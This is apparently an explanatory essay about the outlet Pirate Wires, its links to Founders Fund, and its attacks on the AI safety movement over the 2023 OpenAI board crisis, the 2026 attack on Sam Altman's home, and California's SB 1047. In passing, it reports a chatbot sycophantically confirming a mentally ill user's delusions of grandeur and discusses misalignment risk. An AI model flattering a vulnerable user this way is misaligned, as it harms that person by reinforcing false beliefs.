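# Pirate Wires and its criticism of the AI safety movement

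## Who runs Pirate Wires, who pays for it and who reads it

Pirate Wires is an American media company that covers technology, politics and culture. Mike Solana, an executive at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, started it in 2020 and edits it. Most of what it publishes has little to do with artificial intelligence, but its writers have repeatedly criticized AI safety advocates, the people and groups working to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. They likened the movement to a cult after the 2023 board crisis at OpenAI, opposed the California AI bill SB 1047, and accused Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, of a conflict of interest. Given that accusation, it is fair to ask what interests Pirate Wires itself has.

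### The movements and the insults

Pirate Wires' coverage of AI often mentions effective altruism (EA) and Open Philanthropy. EA is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members work on global poverty or animal welfare. Others concluded that money was best spent reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and they came to see AI as a leading source of that risk. Much of the money for AI safety work came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

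The rationalist community grew out of blogs by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to reason well. Its members worried about AI years before useful chatbots existed. They overlap with EA enough that hostile writers tend to treat the two as one, although many effective altruists have no special interest in AI.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022, and its name is a play on "effective altruism" (EA). Its supporters believe that technology, especially AI, should advance as fast as possible.

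"Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is an insult for someone who wants AI development slowed. A person can want a slowdown because of jobs without expecting a catastrophe, or expect a catastrophe but think a slowdown hopeless. Solana uses "decel" loosely. In *We Are the Media Now* (2024), an essay about his company, he complained of "'eat the rich' type decel shit", by which he seems to mean hostility to technology and business in general.

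### From a podcast to a newsroom

Solana had worked on branding at Founders Fund for years when he started a podcast, *Problematic*, in March 2020. He started the Pirate Wires newsletter that summer. He has said that its name reminded him of pirate radio and internet piracy, among other things. In the post that launched the Pirate Wires website, he recalled sitting at home during the pandemic, watching San Francisco fall apart, and reading prominent journalists who thought this was normal. He disagreed, found that many readers did too, and hired writers and editors.

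Solana first published the newsletter on Substack, a platform in which he is also an investor, then moved it to its own website behind a paywall. His *About Us* page describes four regular newsletters: the Industry, on the business and drama of technology; the White Pill, an optimistic letter on science; Dolores Park, on San Francisco politics; and a flagship letter with features, guest posts and his own column. Pirate Wires also has a daily email and a podcast.

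The staff report news as well as comment on it. By Solana's account, Pirate Wires was the first outlet to cover the furor over Google's Gemini model in early 2024, and it broke the story of why Jack Dorsey, the Twitter co-founder, had left the social network Bluesky. In October 2024 it published an investigation alleging that about 40 Wikipedia editors were running a coordinated campaign against Israel, which Elon Musk reposted. When the outlet reported on a supposed Trump cryptocurrency coin in June 2024, X users attached a note calling the post fake news, and some readers wondered whether someone had hacked the account.

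Solana kept his job at Founders Fund throughout. Its website lists him as Chief Marketing Officer and, in the same short biography, as the founder of Pirate Wires. The hosts of the technology newsletter Newcomer's podcast introduced him by both titles in an October 2025 episode titled *Silicon Valley's Media War*. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and backed Donald Trump in 2016, created Founders Fund, and a 2022 interview for Reason, the libertarian magazine, describes Thiel as Solana's boss. Solana's two jobs are public knowledge, but it is harder to establish how they affect the coverage.

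### Subscribers, advertisers and backers

Founders Fund and Thiel put up money for the newsletter. Solana wrote in early July 2024 that he had raised a financing round 18 months before, around the start of 2023, but he gave neither the sum nor the investors. In Newcomer's *The TRUTH about VC Media* (2025), one of the hosts called Founders Fund "an investor" while talking about Pirate Wires and a talk show with ties to the firm, but he didn't make clear which of the two he meant.

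Readers pay $20 a month or $120 a year. Solana thinks a news company needs its own distribution, paid subscriptions and advertising, and that the online media start-ups of the 2010s failed because they never owned their distribution. He is scathing about writing meant to attract clicks for cheap ad revenue, but he also sells advertising. In October 2024 Pirate Wires announced in its podcast notes that it had partnered with Polymarket, a site where people bet on elections and other events.

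Published figures put Pirate Wires' audience at more than 100,000 subscribers. This most likely counts everybody on its mailing lists, since Solana, the founder, addressed free and paid subscribers separately when he left Substack. It is unclear how many of them pay. Some accounts treat all of them as paying, but 100,000 paying readers would bring in $12 million a year at the annual price, or $24 million at the monthly price. That is hard to reconcile with an essay in which Solana calls the company "technically succeeding" and asks rich supporters to buy 20 gift subscriptions each.

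Who the readers are probably matters more. Christopher Beam, who profiled Solana for The Atlantic in October 2024, called Pirate Wires a "must-read among Silicon Valley's anti-woke crowd". Solana has appealed to that crowd directly, urging founders to stop giving scoops to reporters who dislike them and to take their scoops to a "value-aligned company" instead. "Support the team that doesn't want you liquidated", he added. If the outlet depends on technology executives for information, it has reason to stay on good terms with them, whoever owns it.

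Beam asked whether Silicon Valley money influences the outlet too much, and Solana answered that the company is fully independent. He had already written in his own essay that he criticizes technology businesses "all the time". He has, but the companies he lists are mostly giants such as Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and a venture capital firm risks little by attacking them. A harder test would be a damaging story about a start-up in the Founders Fund portfolio, and one of the Newcomer hosts doubted that Solana would do anything terrible to the firm.

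The same host thought Founders Fund benefited indirectly. A venture firm has to find the next founder before its rivals do, and being associated with something cool helps. On that view, the firm gains if Pirate Wires is lively and widely read, and does not need to dictate its position on any particular bill or company. The host also thought Solana had a writer's temperament, with things to say and too much anger to keep them to himself.

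His record supports this. Solana told Reason that libertarianism had been his animating philosophy since high school, though he drifted left in college. In August 2014, more than eight years before Founders Fund agreed to buy OpenAI shares, he published an essay in Wired titled "Stop Writing Dystopian Sci-Fi—It's Making Us All Fear Technology". His employer's holdings may have influenced his views on AI pessimism, but they didn't create them.

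### What Founders Fund owns

The holdings are large now but were much smaller when Pirate Wires began writing about AI safety. In January 2023, The Information reported that Founders Fund had agreed to buy OpenAI shares from existing holders at a $29 billion valuation. Late that year, OpenAI arranged another share sale at an $86 billion valuation, and Founders Fund bought nothing. The firm was largely avoiding generative AI at the time. Some investors then thought prices were too high and competition from Google and Amazon was too strong.

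Founders Fund returned in 2025, joining OpenAI's August funding round, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the firm had co-led its $30 billion round at a $380 billion valuation. A report from UDLAP Observatorio Global, a Mexican university's news observatory, called this Founders Fund's first direct investment in Anthropic and noted that few firms held significant stakes in both labs.

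Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Stoke Brisk Pace of VC Fundraising* that Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, spent a $4.6 billion fund within about a year on seven start-ups, at an average of $600 million each. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI coding company Cognition. The firm then raised another $6 billion. Bloomberg's *Thiel's Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026) reports that $1.5 billion of that came from senior management and employees, including Thiel. It would be useful to know whether Solana has money in any of these funds.

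The firm also has older interests in military and intelligence software. It was the first institutional investor in Palantir, the data analytics company. Mascarenhas reported in 2024 that the firm had joined every funding round of Anduril, a defense start-up co-founded by Trae Stephens, a partner at the firm, and was preparing to invest another $400 million.

One simple explanation is that Founders Fund's marketing chief attacks AI safety because safety rules threaten the AI companies the firm owns shares in. The dates give this explanation some support. During the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023, the firm owned OpenAI shares that the late-2023 sale priced at about three times what it had agreed to pay, and it had an obvious reason to want the company to survive intact. As far as the public record shows, it still owned OpenAI stock in the summer of 2024, when Pirate Wires wrote about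 SB 1047 and Hendrycks.

The Anthropic stake fits less well, because former OpenAI employees founded the company with safety as their stated purpose, and it has deeper historical ties to EA than any other large AI company. A Founders Fund employee who mocks effective altruists in 2026 is mocking, among others, people who helped build one of his firm's biggest investments. The stake came about a year and a half after the last of the three disputes, so it can't excuse anything Pirate Wires published in 2023 or 2024, but it matters when reading the outlet's AI coverage from February 2026 on.

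### Disclosure

Pirate Wires discloses conflicts of interest at least sometimes. In December 2024 it reported that employees of Kalshi, a prediction market, were secretly paying social media personalities to accuse Shayne Coplan, the chief executive of the rival Polymarket, of illegal activity. Polymarket was a Pirate Wires advertiser, and the report disclosed this. The story held up rather well. TechCrunch reported the same month that Kalshi's chief executive had admitted, in a since-deleted podcast segment, to enlisting influencers against Polymarket.

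The Kalshi story helped an advertiser, but it stated the conflict plainly and made an allegation that another outlet could check. Solana, who rejects the neutral voice of older newspapers, wrote in *We Are the Media Now* that "The more we share our biases, the more our readers trust us". Sharing a bias is easier than disclosing an interest, though. Regular readers know that Solana likes technology companies, but a casual reader who follows a link to one article about AI regulation may not know that its editor works for an OpenAI shareholder. The Kalshi note concerned an advertiser, so it doesn't show whether such an article would mention that connection.

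### Among the pro-technology media

Pirate Wires is part of a wider effort by technology investors to reach the public without going through the established press. People in the industry call this "going direct". Zoë Bernard described the trend in Business Insider in July 2024, under a headline that described tech elites as "taking a page from Fox News". The entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, its most vocal advocate, explained why he thinks it is now necessary in *Balaji on How Tech Truly Wins Media* (2025), a conversation with Erik Torenberg on a show from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

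The best-known product is the *All-In* podcast, in which four technology investors discuss business and politics. Andreessen Horowitz has its own shows. Its written publication, *Future*, failed, and in 2025 it brought in Torenberg as a general partner, along with his podcast company, Turpentine. TBPN, a three-hour daily live show that John Coogan and Jordi Hays launched in late 2024, is styled after sports television. Coogan had long been an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund. "We're incredibly pro-tech", Hays said in The New Yorker's *"TBPN" and the Rise of the Tech-Friendly Talk Show* (2026), and he called himself and Coogan fans.

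OpenAI bought TBPN in April 2026. UnHerd, a British opinion magazine, put the price in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The show averaged about 70,000 viewers an episode, and Coogan estimated its ideal audience at about 200,000 founders, executives and people near them. In *OpenAI acquires TBPN*, Fidji Simo (2026) promised that the hosts would keep choosing their guests and making their own editorial decisions. She also placed them in OpenAI's strategy organization, reporting to Chris Lehane, and said she wanted their help with marketing outside the show. According to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on the company. By comparison, Pirate Wires' link to Founders Fund looks fairly loose.

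Like these shows, Pirate Wires has an audience of insiders, affection for founders, and a grievance against the press, but it also has enemies. Guests go on TBPN knowing that nobody will grill them, and the hosts mostly avoid politics, whereas Pirate Wires publishes written reports that name people and accuse them of things. Those people can answer a report line by line, and outsiders can compare it with documents, which is much harder to do with three hours of banter. The Newcomer hosts complained that the going-direct crowd wants the audience of journalism without its ethical burden, and argued that responsibility should grow with reach. By that argument, Pirate Wires should meet the ordinary standards of a newsroom.

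Observers disagree about Pirate Wires' politics. Politico called it "libertarian"-leaning in October 2024, and The Guardian called it a "conservative newsletter" in spring 2025. Alexander Nazaryan, in UnHerd, called it "MAGA-adjacent". Jeffrey Goldberg, The Atlantic's editor-in-chief, said it offered good insight into "MAGA thinking" in Silicon Valley, which describes its readers as much as its writers. The journalist Radley Balko, whom Pirate Wires had criticized, called it a "rich-people-backed platform". Trae Stephens of Founders Fund told Bernard that it was "techno-optimistic" and that reading it was like being inside Solana's brain.

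Solana doesn't accept the last label, though he says it doesn't offend him. He says that he values technology and business as such and that he freely criticizes particular companies. The opinions Beam collected at the start of *The Most Opinionated Man in America* (2024) don't fit neatly under any of the other labels: that Trump is "the greatest clown in human history", that the court cases against him were fake, that J. D. Vance would be great in the White House, and that the Capitol rioters should have been shot. Solana later took back that last opinion.

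## The OpenAI board crisis and the charge that AI safety is a cult

Ten months before he called AI safety a cult, Solana expected AI to bring "neutral chaos" rather than the robot heaven or robot hell that people had argued over for decades. His essay *Chaos (A Future History of Artificial Intelligence)* dates from about January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and the entrepreneur Josh Browder had just announced a plan to try out a robot lawyer in court. Solana thought the AI of the day was nowhere near powerful enough to end the world by accident, but he also noticed that nobody building it could say what it was for.

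Solana blamed the habit of imagining AI's future as either heaven or hell partly on science fiction, which tends to add one new technology to an otherwise unchanged world. In the film *Her*, an AI helps the hero with his job writing greeting cards, but an AI that capable could write millions of them for almost nothing, and his job would no longer exist. Solana expected AI to take over such work quietly, along with accounting, coding and most legal work. The people who trained the systems would then hold power that looked impartial. A robot judge, for example, would have to learn from somebody's past rulings, and a human would have to choose between Antonin Scalia's approach and Ketanji Brown Jackson's.

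In AI safety, "alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Solana knew the standard worry that a badly trained machine might turn everyone into paperclips while following orders. He set it aside because even Yudkowsky thought ChatGPT was not that kind of machine. Solana joked that Yudkowsky had given humanity at least five more years. In the meantime, Solana wrote, "the only alignment that matters is an alignment of values" between the people who control the robots and everyone else. He ended by asking who watches the watchmen.

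The argument depends on timing. Solana called misalignment a distant idea, not a confused one, and five years from January 2023 is January 2028. Misalignment and concentrated ownership are also connected, since it matters less who owns a system if nobody can control it. But his worry about a handful of companies holding a centralizing technology was reasonable, and many AI safety advocates share it. That worry is hard to reconcile with the position he took in November.

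### Solana's explanation of the firing

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the founder of Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. He was chief executive again within five days. Solana published *OpenAI, the Complete Story* around Thanksgiving. He blamed "a handful of decel cult members" who he said had taken over the nonprofit and tried to cripple the company to save the world from a demon.

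He began by arguing that even "the most evil, blood-sucking board" of a private company normally gains when the company does, whereas OpenAI's directors held no equity in the business they controlled. This was broadly true and deliberate, because OpenAI wanted a majority of directors who could put the nonprofit's mission ahead of investors' returns. One exception was Sutskever, an employee who later testified that he had a financial interest in OpenAI.

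Solana then listed the directors' connections. Toner and McCauley sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization. McCauley also sat on the UK board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Moskovitz, had invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. These facts are accurate, and Roberts (2023) had already written about the two women's ties to the movement in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*.

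But Solana also wrote that a cult controlled, or at least heavily influenced, almost the whole board. The board had six members when it fired Altman, including Altman himself and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Solana showed that two of the six had EA ties. He could only ask whether the others had fooled Sutskever, and the conflict of interest he found for D'Angelo was a competing product. He listed other people's conflicts of interest without mentioning that his own employer owned OpenAI shares.

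Solana ruled out money as a motive and argued that the directors wanted status among other effective altruists, above all the admiration of Yudkowsky, whom he called the "atheist Pope of Rationalism". As evidence, he cited Yudkowsky's posts about the firing, which he found either narcissistic or revealing, and Yudkowsky's later denial, which nobody had asked for, that he had influenced the board. Since Solana took both the comments and the denial as signs of influence, it is hard to see what Yudkowsky could have posted that would have counted against the theory. People without equity also have motives other than status, such as duty, fear, or anger at a colleague they no longer trust.

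Finally, Solana argued that effective altruists had started out with neglected causes, some of them sensible, until the risk of extinction from AI crowded out the rest and became "a kind of obsessive faith for atheists". Much of the surrounding text is insult. He called Toner the "decel queen of darkness" and nicknamed Yudkowsky "Bomb the Data Centers", a reference to a March 2023 article in Time. In it, Yudkowsky argued that governments should agree to stop large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. That proposal is extreme, but it concerns states enforcing an agreement, which the nickname leaves out.

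Others in the industry said similar things that week. Roberts quoted Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, on a possible "EA, decel, AI safety coup". The most cult-like behavior in the column was Sutskever's. He was one of the people who had done the most to build AI, and his connection to EA was unclear. The Atlantic had reported that he led OpenAI's staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). He had also burned a wooden effigy of an AI that didn't share its makers' goals.

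Solana partly recognized the problem. He wrote that after the firing, Silicon Valley settled on a single opinion, which he largely shared, and voiced it so loudly that obvious questions got lost, such as who had designed OpenAI's corporate structure and what Microsoft's control of such a powerful technology would mean for censorship and competition. "Our own cult, perhaps?" he asked. A friend who worked on another language model told him the choice seemed to be decels or Microsoft, "which is insane". Solana still thought Microsoft was probably the better of the two, but he ended by asking why his side had cheered.

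These are the best paragraphs in the essay, and they return to the question that closed "Chaos". OpenAI's board was one attempt to have somebody watch the watchmen, and Solana had spent most of the essay mocking it.

### What came out afterwards

Solana's account of why the directors fired Altman has held up less well than the rest of his essay. The directors had explained almost nothing when he wrote it. He guessed that their hints of misconduct were invented, exaggerated or miscommunicated, and joked that they had fired Altman for being "a bad texter".

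In December 2023 the Washington Post reported that a small number of senior leaders had gone to the board that fall with complaints about Altman, including that he had been psychologically abusive to employees. In May 2024 Toner said on *The TED AI Show* that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. She said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

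In October 2023 Helen Toner, an OpenAI director, co-wrote an academic paper that praised Anthropic's caution and seemed to criticize OpenAI for feeding the hype about AI. Solana called this publicly attacking the company, which is strong language for a few passages in an academic paper, but Sam Altman did object to the paper. According to The New Yorker, he approached other directors one by one about replacing her, and when they discussed it with each other, some felt that he had misrepresented them as being in favor. A person familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board.

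Toner has an obvious interest in this version, so Sutskever's account matters more. Within days of the firing, he had publicly regretted it and joined the call for Altman's return. In October 2025, he testified in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo at the request of the independent directors. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. By this account, he supplied much of the case himself, whereas Solana had wondered whether effective altruists talked him into it. Sutskever also conceded that he had relied on secondhand reports, so his testimony is better evidence of why the board acted than of whether Altman deserved to be fired.

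Some of the testimony supports Solana's criticism. Sutskever recalled that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic during the crisis, and that Toner was the most supportive. He also recalled her saying that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Solana had taken that remark from the New York Times and made it stronger, writing that destruction would *fulfill* her mission. OpenAI's charter puts its duty to humanity first, so the original remark was defensible, though it was a terrible thing to tell a frightened staff.

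A new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024, and put Altman back on the board. WilmerHale concluded that the firing came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The review was narrow, and OpenAI had reason to welcome a finding that safety wasn't the issue. Still, the finding doesn't fit Solana's story of believers attacking the company to stop a dangerous machine. Toner's and Sutskever's accounts don't fit it either, because they mainly concern Altman's honesty.

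Effective altruism (EA) did play a part in the crisis. The Wall Street Journal reported that shortly before the firing, Sutskever saw executives in a Slack channel discussing the need to shed OpenAI's associations with the movement. So Solana was right that EA divided the company and right about who had ties to it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Yudkowsky steered the directors or that they voted to impress their friends.

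Solana's prediction was better than his explanation of the crisis. He wrote that with Altman secure, "off will come the AI safety wheels". In 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, but never provided it. Sutskever, who helped lead the team, left in May 2024. The shortage may have started before the crisis, but it gives some support to directors who doubted what Altman told them about safety.

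The argument about Altman's honesty continues. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses the two reporters' 16,000-word New Yorker article, whose title includes the question of whether he can be trusted. Musk's lawsuit reached opening statements the same month, April 2026, according to The Information.

### Can a cult be right?

Even if Solana had been right about the group's psychology, it wouldn't follow that the group was wrong about AI, just as someone who takes up climate science to impress friends can still be right about carbon dioxide.

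A group's psychology affects how much weight outsiders should give its beliefs. If a thousand people believe something because ten people they admire believe it, an outsider should count closer to ten opinions than a thousand, and fewer still if dissenters lose friends or jobs. Most readers can't judge technical arguments about AI and have to rely on signals like these, so Solana's charge is relevant to them. Readers who can follow the arguments should look at those instead, but his essay doesn't discuss any of them.

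Solana assumed that a financial stake keeps a board sane, but a stake also gives people a reason to disbelieve bad news about their product. Many of the employees who threatened to leave stood to make a great deal of money from a share sale OpenAI was then arranging.

A critic can also call a group a cult without doubting that AI is dangerous. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, D'Ancona (2026) used the word for Anthropic, which he said makes "pious claims" about averting an AI apocalypse. He complained that the company is bringing the apocalypse closer.

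Yudkowsky had answered the charge long before Solana made it. In a 2007 essay, *Every Cause Wants To Be a Cult*, he argued that any group with an unusual goal, whether good, bad or silly, drifts toward cultishness unless its members keep resisting. On this view, rationalists should expect conformity and status-seeking among themselves and should fight them, but these are tendencies of human groups and aren't evidence about AI. Effective altruists also argue publicly, on their own forum, over whether Yudkowsky's case for near-certain extinction is sound.

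I think the better reply, though, points to people outside the group.

In May 2023, six months before the crisis, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman signed it too. Solana argued that Altman needed the effective altruists' support and went to their church to get it. That may be true, but it can't explain why Hinton signed, since he had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks.

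By 2026 the worry had spread much further. Jacob Coxon, who helped train Anthropic's models, resigned in September because he thought the labs were "gambling with our lives", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the labs slow their most advanced research. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) argued that he should have gone further. Siegler (2026) wrote in *AI's "No Fate" Future* that the fear had spread beyond fringe forums and that his family kept messaging him about it. Not all of this is independent evidence, since Anthropic has deep roots in EA and a popular fear can also spread by imitation, but Solana's phrase "small, insular group" no longer describes the people who are worried.

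### Solana's own worries since 2023

Solana has continued to worry more about what AI does to people than about what it might do by itself. According to TBPN Digest's *Mike Solana on DC culture shock, the Ezra Klein 'abundance' rebrand* (2025), he dismissed most AI predictions as noise when he appeared on the technology talk show TBPN in May 2025, because forecasters gain from making strong claims. But he also said he first became genuinely concerned about AI risk when he watched a chatbot confirm the delusions of grandeur of a user who seemed to be mentally ill.

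Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that the model tells users what they want to hear. Many AI safety researchers regard it as a mild case of misalignment, though the Digest contrasts the two. Developers train models partly on people's approval, so the models learn to please people even though the developers wanted them to be accurate. If these researchers are right, the first AI risk that really troubled Solana was a small version of the problem he had postponed in "Chaos".

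Later that year, in "Slop World", an essay that Pirate Wires included in its review of 2025, he complained about fake accounts, undisclosed paid influence and AI-generated content. "The dead internet is on our doorstep", he wrote, meaning an internet where most posts come from machines. He had predicted in "Chaos" that robots would pass for people online and that "information cops" would hunt them down.

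### The firebombing of Altman's home

Federal prosecutors allege that early on April 10, 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* describes a document that investigators say he was carrying. In it he wrote of a plan to kill Altman and of humanity's "impending extinction", and appeared to list other AI executives. Gunfire followed at the same house within three days, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, but the authorities tied only the firebombing to hatred of AI.

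Solana had called the movement a doomsday cult in 2023, and now others accused it of producing violence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". According to NonZero Newsletter, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that spreading such ideas has consequences. The investor Garry Tan went furthest. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, he called the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology.

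Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made a more careful case to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. She granted that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, never advocates violence, but argued that when prominent figures keep insisting extinction is imminent, "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" can become radicals without anybody telling them to.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, condemned the attack and said the suspect had no role in the group. He had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. According to PauseAI's account in Fortune, none explicitly called for violence, though one was ambiguous. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Tan's site, Garry's List (2026), claimed he held six "community roles" in PauseAI. A Discord role is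 a label on a user's account, which members can often pick themselves. It doesn't make someone an officer of the group, so both statements may be true.

Stop AI, a separate group that protests at the labs' offices, said that Moreno-Gama had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after being told firmly that it would. But one of the group's founders, Sam Kirchner, allegedly assaulted a colleague in 2025 during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. That November, OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place after callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. Elmore told Goldman that she had thrown both of Stop AI's founders out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law.

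If the document is genuine, fear of extinction was part of the suspect's motive, and advocates can't dismiss that. A true warning can also set off an unstable person, so the motive doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. Still, people who issue warnings have reason to choose their words carefully and to watch for followers who are in trouble. Tech Policy Press published an argument for less apocalyptic language on these grounds, citing the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, who justified his bombs by the disaster he thought technology would bring.

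Some advocates accept much of this. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that blaming the AI safety community was wrong but that preventing radicalization "needs to be an active, ongoing effort". Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read blogger on AI risk, wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence is immoral and ineffective: "Nothing hurts your cause more." Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping people who want a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring the concerns of those who want a pause would feed resentment.

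Critics of the industry replied that AI executives talk this way too. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had started the heated rhetoric. Altman himself has warned of extreme outcomes from AI. Hours after the attack, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

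## The case Pirate Wires made against SB 1047

Less than three months after the OpenAI crisis, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have turned some of the AI safety movement's ideas into law. One of its three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and Pirate Wires published articles against it from then until the Assembly voted in August. Solana's theory about the OpenAI board had depended on guesses about people's motives, but readers can check the outlet's objections to SB 1047 against the bill's public text.

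### What the bill required in July 2024

The bill defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It applied only to companies that trained a covered model or that fine-tuned (further trained) one using at least 3×10^25 operations.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) rewrote much of the bill in June. The new version required developers to protect a model against theft and misuse before training it, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with specific tests. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered casualties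 or damage on that scale from a model's autonomous actions, if those actions would be a serious or violent felony when committed by a human.

Under the bill, developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. From 2028, they would also need a certificate from an outside auditor. The state's Attorney General would enforce these rules in court, with fines of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

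No model had yet met the bill's computing threshold. In *California’s Controversial AI Bill*, part of the Pirate Wires "Cheat Sheet" of July 17, 2024, Friedman wrote that the largest known training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5×10^25 operations, or half the threshold. She added that the computing power used for the biggest models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and she expected several to exceed the threshold "within the next year or so".

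Her own figures imply a faster pace. Computing power doubles in six months at fourfold annual growth, and in a little over five months at fivefold growth. The committee put the most advanced models at about a tenth of the threshold instead of half, and at those rates they would reach it in 17 to 20 months. On either estimate, the largest labs would have had to plan for the law almost at once, while nearly everyone else could have ignored it.

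### Vague duties and sworn statements

Friedman's best objection was that many of the duties were vague. She wrote that leading AI scientists would disagree about how to meet them, citing Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of Google Brain. A developer had to design its own tests and give "reasonable assurance" that its model posed no "unreasonable risk". If something went wrong, a court might decide long afterwards that the tests had been inadequate.

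The committee called the requirements "not onerous" but admitted that "the devil will be in the details". It also doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of a model after others had fine-tuned it heavily. Critics had already been right about a provision in an earlier version that let developers claim an exemption by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and the committee dropped the exemption. Still, legislators often use the word "reasonable" because they can't list every precaution in advance, and a precise list of AI tests would have been out of date within a year or two.

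Friedman also wrote that the bill made "AI researchers" swear that their models posed no unreasonable risk, although scientists had reached no consensus on what harm such models could do. The June text required the signature of the chief technology officer or someone more senior. That officer had to certify that the company had complied with the bill, and describe the harms the model might cause and the risk that the safeguards would fail. Friedman still had a point about what the signer was swearing to, because the bill forbade releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anyone who certified compliance was in effect swearing that there was no such risk.

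But an honest misjudgment isn't perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, explains that a perjury conviction in California requires a person to willfully state as true something they know is false. The bill also specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". As with a tax return, an officer who believed what they signed would not have committed perjury, even if another officer had signed the opposite statement about the same model.

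Y Combinator, the start-up investor, went much further than Friedman, promoting the idea that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Friedman never wrote that, but she mentioned the penalty of perjury twice without explaining it, so her readers could easily have come away with the same idea. Brookings acknowledges one real worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might have used the perjury clause against a company, but adds that prosecutors rarely bring such charges and rarely win them.

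### When a model acts on its own

Friedman's clearest mistake was about safety incidents. Her list of things a developer might have to report within 72 hours included any case of a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", and she added that it would not matter whether the behavior was harmful.

The words she quoted are in the bill, but they are one item in a list, and the list's opening requires every incident to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". That opening is in the June text and in the August text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces, so it was almost certainly there in July.

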